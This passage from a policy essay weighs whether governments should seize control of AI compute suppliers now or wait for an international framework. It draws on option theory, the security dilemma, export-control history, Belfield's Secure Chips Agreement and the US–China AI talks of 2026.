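The early theory of option value described a company deciding alone. Grenadier (2002) modelled competing companies instead and found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait". In the extreme case, two rivals want the same prize and the first to move takes all of it. Each then wants to move just before the other, and the option to wait becomes worthless. In the worked example, an active rival lowers q.

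This is the most serious objection to waiting, but for compute it applies to some governments more than others. China is unlikely to be able to buy Nvidia or ASML, because the American and Dutch governments would almost certainly block the sale. The United States' chance of buying into Nvidia later depends more on the share price and the law than on what Beijing does. Q is likely to be lower for a small state, because its larger allies may decide the matter first.

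A rival can also gain by going second. The first company in a new market makes mistakes that later entrants avoid, though if every company hopes to follow, all of them may wait too long. China gained from going second in October 2025, when it based its rare-earth controls on the American foreign direct product rule, a legal method that the United States had spent years working out.

Even without a rival buyer, a country that hosts a supplier and delays a decision on exports still lets other countries buy and build up a stock of chips and machines. Anyone who argues for waiting has to defend those sales as well as the delay.

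### The security dilemma

Waiting might still be wise if acting would make other states more dangerous. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. A state that feels unsafe takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe and respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before, even though nobody wanted a fight. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

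Some measures on chips look more defensive than others. A subsidised factory in Arizona adds to American supply and takes nothing from China, while a ban on chip sales to China is clearly meant to hold it back. A government stake in Nvidia would be more ambiguous. Washington might want it for the profits or to decide who gets chips, and a cautious foreign government would have to plan for the second possibility.

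Jervis's comparison of attack with defence also applies roughly to compute supply. When a stage of the supply chain has a single supplier and a state can secure it before others react, moving first has some of the benefits of a surprise attack, so every government has a reason to hurry. Governments gain less from speed when buyers can quickly find substitutes.

The security dilemma assumes that each side mainly wants to be safe. Someone who believes that China, or the United States, is seeking dominance will think that restraint only gives that country more time. Waiting also doesn't fully remove the dilemma, because a rival can't easily tell whether a government is holding back or still preparing.

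### Sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bid by one country for dominance in AI would invite preventive sabotage by rivals that feared falling permanently behind. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a government that took control of the chip supply to get far ahead would make its own data centres and factories targets.

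On the other side, control of a supplier takes years to have much effect, so a rival may never have to choose between attacking and losing. Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers and journalists widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without ending Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves want the United States to make more AI chips at home, so they evidently don't expect every attempt to secure supply to bring an attack.

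The danger seems greatest if a state both controls suppliers and openly tries to build a decisive AI system before anyone else. The US government's purchase of a tenth of Intel fell far short of that.

### A rush for substitutes

Woodward and Rogoyski use the precedent of satellite navigation to show how the mere possibility of losing access can drive others to build alternatives. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded with Galileo despite its alliance with the United States, China responded with BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS system. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

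This supports the prediction that states will pay for duplicates if they can't rely on a promise. But the duplicates took a long time to build. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and people all over the world still use GPS. A government that wanted leverage for ten years might accept that outcome.

Substitutes for chips cost the original supplier more than substitutes for GPS did. The GPS signal is free, so the United States lost no revenue when phones began to use Galileo as well. When a Chinese data centre switches to Huawei, Nvidia loses a sale and Huawei gains money for research. However, China can't yet make the machines that a working AI chip industry needs, whereas Europe already had the rockets and engineers to launch satellites.

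### Taiwan

One argument against chip controls is that they make a war over Taiwan more likely by reducing China's dependence on the island. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that a China cut off from TSMC's best chips would lose less if a war destroyed the factories, while the United States would still lose a great deal. He would rather sell China chips made in Taiwan and restrict its access to the machines it needs to make its own.

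Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the dependence on Taiwan itself as the danger, because a Chinese attack could cut off the American supply of AI chips no matter how patient Washington had been. They therefore favor starting to build factories elsewhere now.

Thompson is right that the controls remove one reason for China not to attack Taiwan. But Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before the island made chips, and losing advanced processors may matter little compared with the sanctions, military losses and risk of nuclear escalation that a war would bring. Four years of controls have passed without an invasion, but this is weak evidence against Thompson's argument, since an invasion was unlikely in any given year. These arguments favour different steps, and a government worried about both dangers could build factories elsewhere while continuing to sell China some chips from Taiwan.

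### Leaders and challengers

The United States leads in AI, and it can delay using some powers more safely than others. Nvidia will still be under American jurisdiction in 2030 unless something extraordinary happens, so waiting to buy shares mainly risks a higher price. But chips sold to China in the meantime will already be in Chinese data centres. An American government that wanted to preserve its lead would therefore have more reason to decide early on exports than on ownership.

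Waiting offers less to China, the challenger. It can't get control of ASML or Nvidia now and has little hope of doing so later, so q is close to zero for those suppliers. Its main early step is to build its own industry, which helps it whether or not the controls last. A framework that guaranteed access to chips could benefit China greatly, but one that froze each country's present share of compute would leave it permanently behind. The Soviet Union objected on similar grounds to the American plan for atomic energy in 1946. The commitment problem also makes it hard for Beijing to trust a guarantee of access.

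### South Korea's hedging

A state that hosts a key supplier but can't defend it alone has a harder choice, since both the United States and China can punish it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea as delaying and hedging by working with both powers and putting off commitments it couldn't take back. South Korea relies on its alliance with the United States, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024.

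The American export controls of 2022 threatened plants that Samsung and SK hynix had already built in China. South Korea obtained waivers that let the companies keep bringing in American equipment without a licence for each shipment. Tran compares these waivers to options in investment theory, because they gave the companies time to see how long the controls would last before moving billions of dollars of production.

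The comparison is flawed because Washington could cancel the option. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the waivers at the end of the year. It then approved equipment shipments for 2026 only. A one-year permission is enough to keep an existing plant running, but hardly enough to plan a new production line.

Tran also argues that hedging gives South Korea bargaining power. If Washington presses too hard, it may push Seoul towards Beijing, and if Beijing presses too hard, Seoul may cooperate more closely with American controls. The second threat is more credible because South Korea depends on American forces for its defence. Washington also had its own interest in keeping two allied memory makers healthy, which could be a simpler explanation for the waivers. Tran does not claim that Seoul followed a deliberate plan, and a government with no strategy beyond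 protecting its largest companies might have asked for the same exemptions.

While South Korea postpones choosing between the great powers, it also plans to develop its own AI. The plans include a 100-trillion-won fund (roughly $70 billion), which Tran counts as a further hedge. This approach fits the logic of option value well, because domestic capacity is useful whichever way South Korea chooses.

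### How much pressure a host can resist

A model of coercion in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) helps explain when a host can safely wait. In the model, one country threatens to halt trade unless another makes a concession. The concession it can get is worth half the difference between the political damage each would suffer from the halt. If the damage would be 60 to the target and 20 to the country making the threat, the concession is worth 20. If both would suffer equally, the country making the threat gets nothing.

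A host can therefore protect itself by reducing its own losses or by making sure that others would lose a lot too. South Korea's memory chips protect it in the second way. In Kranz's model, a public willing to put up with shortages has the same effect as a larger secure supply, because its government faces less pressure to give in.

The Netherlands has more to withhold than South Korea, since nobody else makes EUV scanners, but it has less room for ambiguity. South Korean companies can sell memory to both the United States and China under different conditions, while the Dutch government has to approve or refuse a licence for a scanner to go to China. It kept control of those decisions for two further ASML models by taking over their licensing in September 2024. The pending Match Act could take that control away after a few months of talks. If a host country in that position waits, an ally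 may end up making the decision.

Singapore's strengths are data centres, networks and rules. Tran argues that partnerships in these fields are easier to reverse than a chip factory, which seems to give Singapore more freedom, but they were easier to reverse only until governments began to regulate who rents the chips. Since the American rule of November 2026, companies in Singapore have needed licences for many advanced processors, and a country that has made itself a regional centre for cloud computing has more to lose from such a rule.

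### Buyers with no supplier

Most countries host no important compute supplier, so acting early would mean building their own AI systems or the data centres to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski separate the two because their costs differ so much. Keeping up with the leading models costs billions of dollars, and more each year. Domestic data centres that can run existing models for government and essential services cost tens to low hundreds of millions. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million, and a team able to test and operate such systems costs tens of millions a year.

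Waiting makes it cheaper for a country to train its own model, if it doesn't need the latest abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that in 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. But there is no benefit in waiting to test a fallback until a supplier has cut the country off. For example, the recommended setup for running the open-weight model Kimi K3 is at least 64 AI processors working together, and a country has to have those before the crisis.

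Spending more on AI doesn't necessarily make a country independent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, yet it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. According to a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 per cent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Many of these countries now depend on American chips instead of an American cloud company.

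Even rich buyers remain far behind the leaders. The European Union plans four or five large AI centres with about 100,000 processors each, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. These buyers would lose a race to control compute, so they have more to gain from agreed rules than either great power does, though they are also the least able to bring such rules about.

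### Between acting and waiting

A government can pay to keep an opportunity open without taking it. Suppose the state in the worked example spends 1 now to raise its chance of getting control later from 0.3 to 0.8. Waiting is then worth 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 5 for acting at once and 3 for waiting unprepared.

A government could reserve capacity by paying a foundry or cloud company for the right to buy a set amount of output in an emergency. Belgium gave the Combined Development Trust a similar right when it granted the Trust first refusal on the Congo's uranium. The foundry would have to keep some machines idle or promise to put the government ahead of other customers, and either would be expensive while factories are full. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate such purchase rights, along with exemptions for allies and advance warning of restrictions. A contract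 with a company is not enough, because the company's government can still refuse the export licence.

A government can also hold legal powers without using them. The Netherlands had held the power it used over Nexperia since 1952, and this did not stop Wingtech from buying the company. Other states seem to tolerate a general emergency law more easily than a power aimed at them. The American ability to deny GPS alarmed them more because Washington had spent years degrading the signal. A government preparing a law on chips could limit the alarm by publishing when it would use the law and requiring a new vote before each use. These limits would also make the law slower to use in an emergency.

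Kranz proposes a way to secure domestic production without owning suppliers or banning trade. Suppose a country uses 100 units of some product and wants to make at least 80. Importers need one certificate for each unit they bring in, exporters earn one for each unit they sell abroad, and the government auctions another 20. Imports then can't exceed exports by more than 20, so domestic production can't fall below 80. If a foreign government subsidises its exports to undercut local factories, the price of certificates rises and cancels the effect. The country can also give full or partial credit for imports from suppliers it trusts.

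The government can see from the certificate price what its security target costs, and can change the target if the price is too high. Kranz accepts that the scheme probably breaks current World Trade Organization rules. He also warns against trying it on a small sector such as rare earths, where one domestic producer could hold back output to push up the price. The scheme would suit a broad group of products that several countries already make, such as older chips and ordinary memory. It couldn't secure a domestic supply of EUV scanners for a country where nobody can build one.

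## What a settled international framework would be and how near one is

A government that waits for agreed rules on compute needs to be able to tell when they are in place. Leaders often announce understandings about AI that have no effect on who can buy chips. A framework would count as settled only if the right states have joined, the rules cover the right goods and uses, someone can check compliance, and a state that cheats faces consequences.

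### When rules would count as settled

A settled framework would have to include every state that could make its rules ineffective by staying out. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany supply the chips or the machines and parts needed to make them. China makes some of its own chips and refines most of the minerals used in chipmaking. Countries with large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would also have to join, or developers could move their work there.

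Taiwan is hard to fit into an international framework because it makes most of the advanced processors but few governments recognise it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked around the same problem for decades. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan has not been a member since the early 1970s.

Rules on chip shipments alone would cover too little, because customers can rent access to chips they can't import. The members would have to decide how much compute counts as large, whether to include memory and chipmaking machines, and whether to limit only the training of models or also their use. China would probably want a guarantee that a state in good standing could not lose its supply of chips. The United States could ask for the same guarantee on rare earths.

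Checks have to be fast as well as accurate. A large training run lasts months, so an inspector who visits once a year might find a violation only after the model has been trained.

Nuclear rules have been weakest on penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Chip suppliers could act without the Security Council by refusing to ship a violator the next generation of chips. They seem very unlikely to do this to the United States, since Nvidia is American and Taiwan relies on American protection.

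### Why compute looked governable, and what has changed

Sastry and colleagues named four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure how fast they work. And a few firms dominate several steps of its supply chain. These properties could let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce limits. The paper's contributors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, were a good idea.

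Excludability, the ability of sellers to keep buyers out, has weakened the most since 2024. Before the American rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The new rule targets both routes and has reportedly already slowed work on some Chinese models (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026), so sellers can still exclude buyers if their governments try hard enough.

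Supply is also less concentrated at the design stage. According to Anews, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. In 2024, Belfield could treat the best chips as a product of the United States and its friends. Those countries are still the only source of EUV scanners, but they may no longer be the only source of chips good enough to train a strong model. China makes far fewer of these chips, however.

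Officials can measure compute as easily as before, but it is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. Belfield described 10²⁶ calculations as the emerging threshold at which governments would look more closely at a training run. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, the rate Egan reported, a developer at the end of 2026 could use about a tenth of the calculations to match a model from when Belfield wrote. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models each year, but lowering it subjects more harmless ones to scrutiny.

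The largest sites remain the easiest to detect, and nobody could hide a data centre with half a million processors. But satellite images don't show who rents the machines or what they are computing, and smaller clusters are easy to miss. The November rule begins to apply at about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly a megawatt with their servers and cooling, little enough for an ordinary commercial building to house them.

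### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes basing the existing export controls on a condition that other countries can meet. His model is the NPT, whose members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. For AI, a new international agency would write safety standards for the most advanced models and check whether each country enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could buy again.

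Belfield would build this up from the present controls in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry until someone scraps the chip. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin.
2. Companies keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check a random sample in person.
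3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips. Some would confirm a chip's location or limit how many chips a user can connect. Others would stop a chip working without regular approval, or stop a large training run unless several parties consent.
4. Members withhold the best chips from countries outside the agency's system.

Random audits can work with few inspections. Suppose a cloud company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly passed on 1 per cent of them. If auditors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company has passed on only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. That may be acceptable in a system designed to detect large clusters, but a cheat could collect 100 chips from each of many companies.

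The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds proves the chip is within about 300 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so the method can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't always show where a missing one has gone.

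Remote approval is harder for buyers to accept, because whoever issues the approvals could switch off a foreign data centre during a dispute. Splitting that power between several governments would reassure some buyers, but it would also make it harder to stop a violator allied with one of those governments.

Belfield thinks buyers would have a strong reason to join, because chips age quickly and a country that loses access soon falls behind. Supplier countries would also have reason to join, since they would not want dangerous systems built abroad or their own regulated companies to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by having no rules. Few suppliers would need to agree, because AI supply is much more concentrated than the trade in nuclear goods. The agreement would not apply to ordinary chips, and those it would cover made up less than 1 per cent of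 all high-end chips.

Belfield expects critics to say that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and home-grown chips. He replies that export controls already encourage all three, that smuggling is fairly limited and that an independent Chinese supply is years if not decades away. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because smuggled chips may since have grown to more than a third of the chips Chinese companies own, and two of China's leading developers have turned to domestic chips for training.

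A second complaint is unfairness. Critics of the NPT say that it divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and Belfield accepts that countries such as the Gulf states might resent the same division in AI. He also argues that an agreement offering China a way to regain access would antagonise it less than a plain ban. The ban has loosened a little since then. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could license, according to The Straits Times.

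But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and not include China, because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger over the chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese spying. His plan deals well with coverage, checking and penalties, but without China it would still fail the membership test.

He also says that governments need not decide soon, and that stronger controls preserve the option of such an agreement.

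### A proposal with China in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Its members would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, until someone could show how to proceed safely. The paper comes from a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

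The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to operate where inspectors could watch it. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, a typical rate for training, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit, so nobody could quickly break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. A cluster of 760 H100s would take about 38 days.

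Those limits would rule out training a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By Belfield's figures, its training took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the ceiling. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at anything like today's scale. The proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the ceiling. Inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than chips, because a few people can do it on a whiteboard.

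The American and Chinese governments would accept the same limits and inspections, which would remove one reason for China to refuse. A halt would still leave each country roughly where it was when the halt began. China might prefer that to falling further behind, while the United States would give up the lead it expects to gain. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

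### Clubs of suppliers

Countries that make a sensitive product have often agreed not to sell it to a rival. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which had 17 members by the end. They drew up lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. A member that wanted to make an exception for a communist country generally needed the consent of all the others.

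CoCom made Western computers and machine tools slow, costly and risky for the Soviet Union to obtain, but it could not stop theft or cheating. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold a Soviet shipyard milling machines for submarine propellers, and a Norwegian state arms company supplied the machines' controls. CoCom could not punish either company, but Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and the US Congress barred it from the American market for three years.

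Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and none can veto another's sale. All members must agree to any change to the lists, and Russia has held up many changes since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have therefore introduced similar controls outside the arrangement, which is faster but leaves them without common rules.

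Neither body could have produced a framework that the target accepted. The Soviet Union had no vote on CoCom's lists, made no commitments in return and could not get itself removed from them by admitting inspectors. A group like this can last for decades if its members stay united, but its rules do not limit what the excluded country may build for itself.

Nuclear suppliers went further, forming their own group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and China joined in 2004. Both sold nuclear technology and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, so rivals shared an interest in restraining third parties. Something similar could happen in AI once China exports enough of it. Anews reported that Beijing has already proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

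The newest American-led coalition, Pax Silica, is closer to CoCom than to the nuclear group. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain from minerals through chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the launch, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had signed by the end of February 2026. The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign. The declaration commits signatories to cooperate but provides for no inspections or penalties, and China has not signed it.

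Relations between the supplier countries were poor in late 2026. EU trade ministers discussed the pending Match Act, which could make ASML follow American rules in China. The United States proposed new tariffs on European goods the week before the two sides were to hold their first formal talks on China in more than two years, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that Dutch export controls were for the Netherlands to decide. He and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI and continued talks about export controls, El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. Washington may therefore have trouble keeping the suppliers together, and more trouble bringing in China.

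### Where the talks stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. The two sides described the subject differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Xinhua wrote of AI.

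On 10 November, Bessent set out an agenda that added human control of AI to the planned exchanges on testing and incidents but left out chips. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as upcoming and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place or been postponed.

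Trump and Xi reached an understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding involves the two most important states, but it limits only one use of AI, places no limit on compute, and has no known checks or penalties.

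Trump's position is unclear. After the meeting he said that both leaders wanted regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the same summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. He might accept a narrow bargain with Xi that he could present as a deal between two leaders, but foreign inspectors in American data centres look much less likely.

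In the United States, Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, according to the Associated Press. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Courts cannot enforce it and it does not bind other countries, though auditors who gain experience checking American developers might later be useful to an international body.

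Trump and Xi expect to meet again soon, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An adviser quoted in the article, George Chen of the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, thinks both sides may start with farm trade because it is much easier than chips or AI. At that pace, a framework that passed all four tests would be many years away, unless a serious accident changed what governments were willing to accept.

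### Whether early control brings rules closer

Control over suppliers could help a state establish such a framework. The state could enforce the rules by withholding chips and offer to relax its controls in exchange for inspections. But a rival may refuse rules that would make its weakness permanent.

An example with invented numbers shows when a rival is likely to refuse or accept the proposed rules. Suppose the rival would get a benefit of 100 from compute under free trade but gets 40 under the controls, and inspections would reduce that benefit by 5. If the rules leave the controls as they are, signing would leave the rival with 35, so it refuses. If the rules give it enough access to raise the benefit to 60, signing would leave it with 55, so it accepts. The controls made this agreement possible, since a rival already getting 100 from free trade would have refused 55.

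Now suppose that signing also requires the rival to run down its own chip industry, and that the other side might then break the agreement, leaving the rival with only 20. If the probability of that is p, signing is worth 55 − 35p to the rival, which is more than the 40 it gets without a deal only when p is below about 0.43. Once the rival's own chips are good enough to give it 60 without a deal, it will refuse the same offer even if it trusts the other side completely. So early control can lead to an agreement if the state that has it is willing to give some of it up, can make a believable promise to keep the agreement, and does both before its rival catches up.

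In the deals of 2025, the United States traded away chip controls for minerals and got no rules on AI. Such trades are unpopular in Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained in September that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants legislation, rather than talks with China, to set the policy, according to Roll Call. If the pending bills pass, a president will be less able to offer chip controls in a trade.

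A government that controls compute suppliers may also not want to trade that control away. The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This fits the prediction that a state in a strong position sees less to gain from a bargain, although Trump has also opposed regulation for other reasons.

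Nuclear history gives the pessimists some support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had nuclear bombs, and the two powers jointly promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, after both had built large arsenals. Equality may have made agreement easier. But by then they had also been through the Cuban missile crisis and seen Britain, France and China build bombs, and either experience might have been enough to bring them to agree.

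In a small test in November 2026, new US controls evidently did not end all cooperation with China. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented compute three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Xi met Trump anyway, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times. But Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027, and neither side had to give up any compute to agree on military decisions.

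Better evidence would come from cases where the two views predict different things.

| Event | If early control helps | If early control hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls before a round of talks | China offers limits or inspections in return for relief | China cancels the round or refuses to discuss compute |
| Chinese chips come close to Nvidia's | China loses interest in a deal | China becomes readier to discuss limits as an equal |
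| Washington relaxes a control without asking for anything | China has less reason to bargain | China becomes more open to inspections |

The second event would be the most informative, because neither government can stage it for a negotiation. It would also take the longest to happen, and if the first view is right, a state that waited for it would have lost most of its bargaining power by then.

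Washington could learn sooner whether its chip controls are the main obstacle to an agreement by making China an offer. It could propose inspections of large data centres in both countries and a supply of chips to China that would grow as long as China complied. The suppliers' governments would guarantee that supply. If China accepted inspections but disputed the quantity of chips, it would be objecting to a permanent disadvantage in chips, which relaxing the controls could address. If China refused inspectors whatever the quantity, the controls would not be the main obstacle, and giving them up would not bring an agreement.
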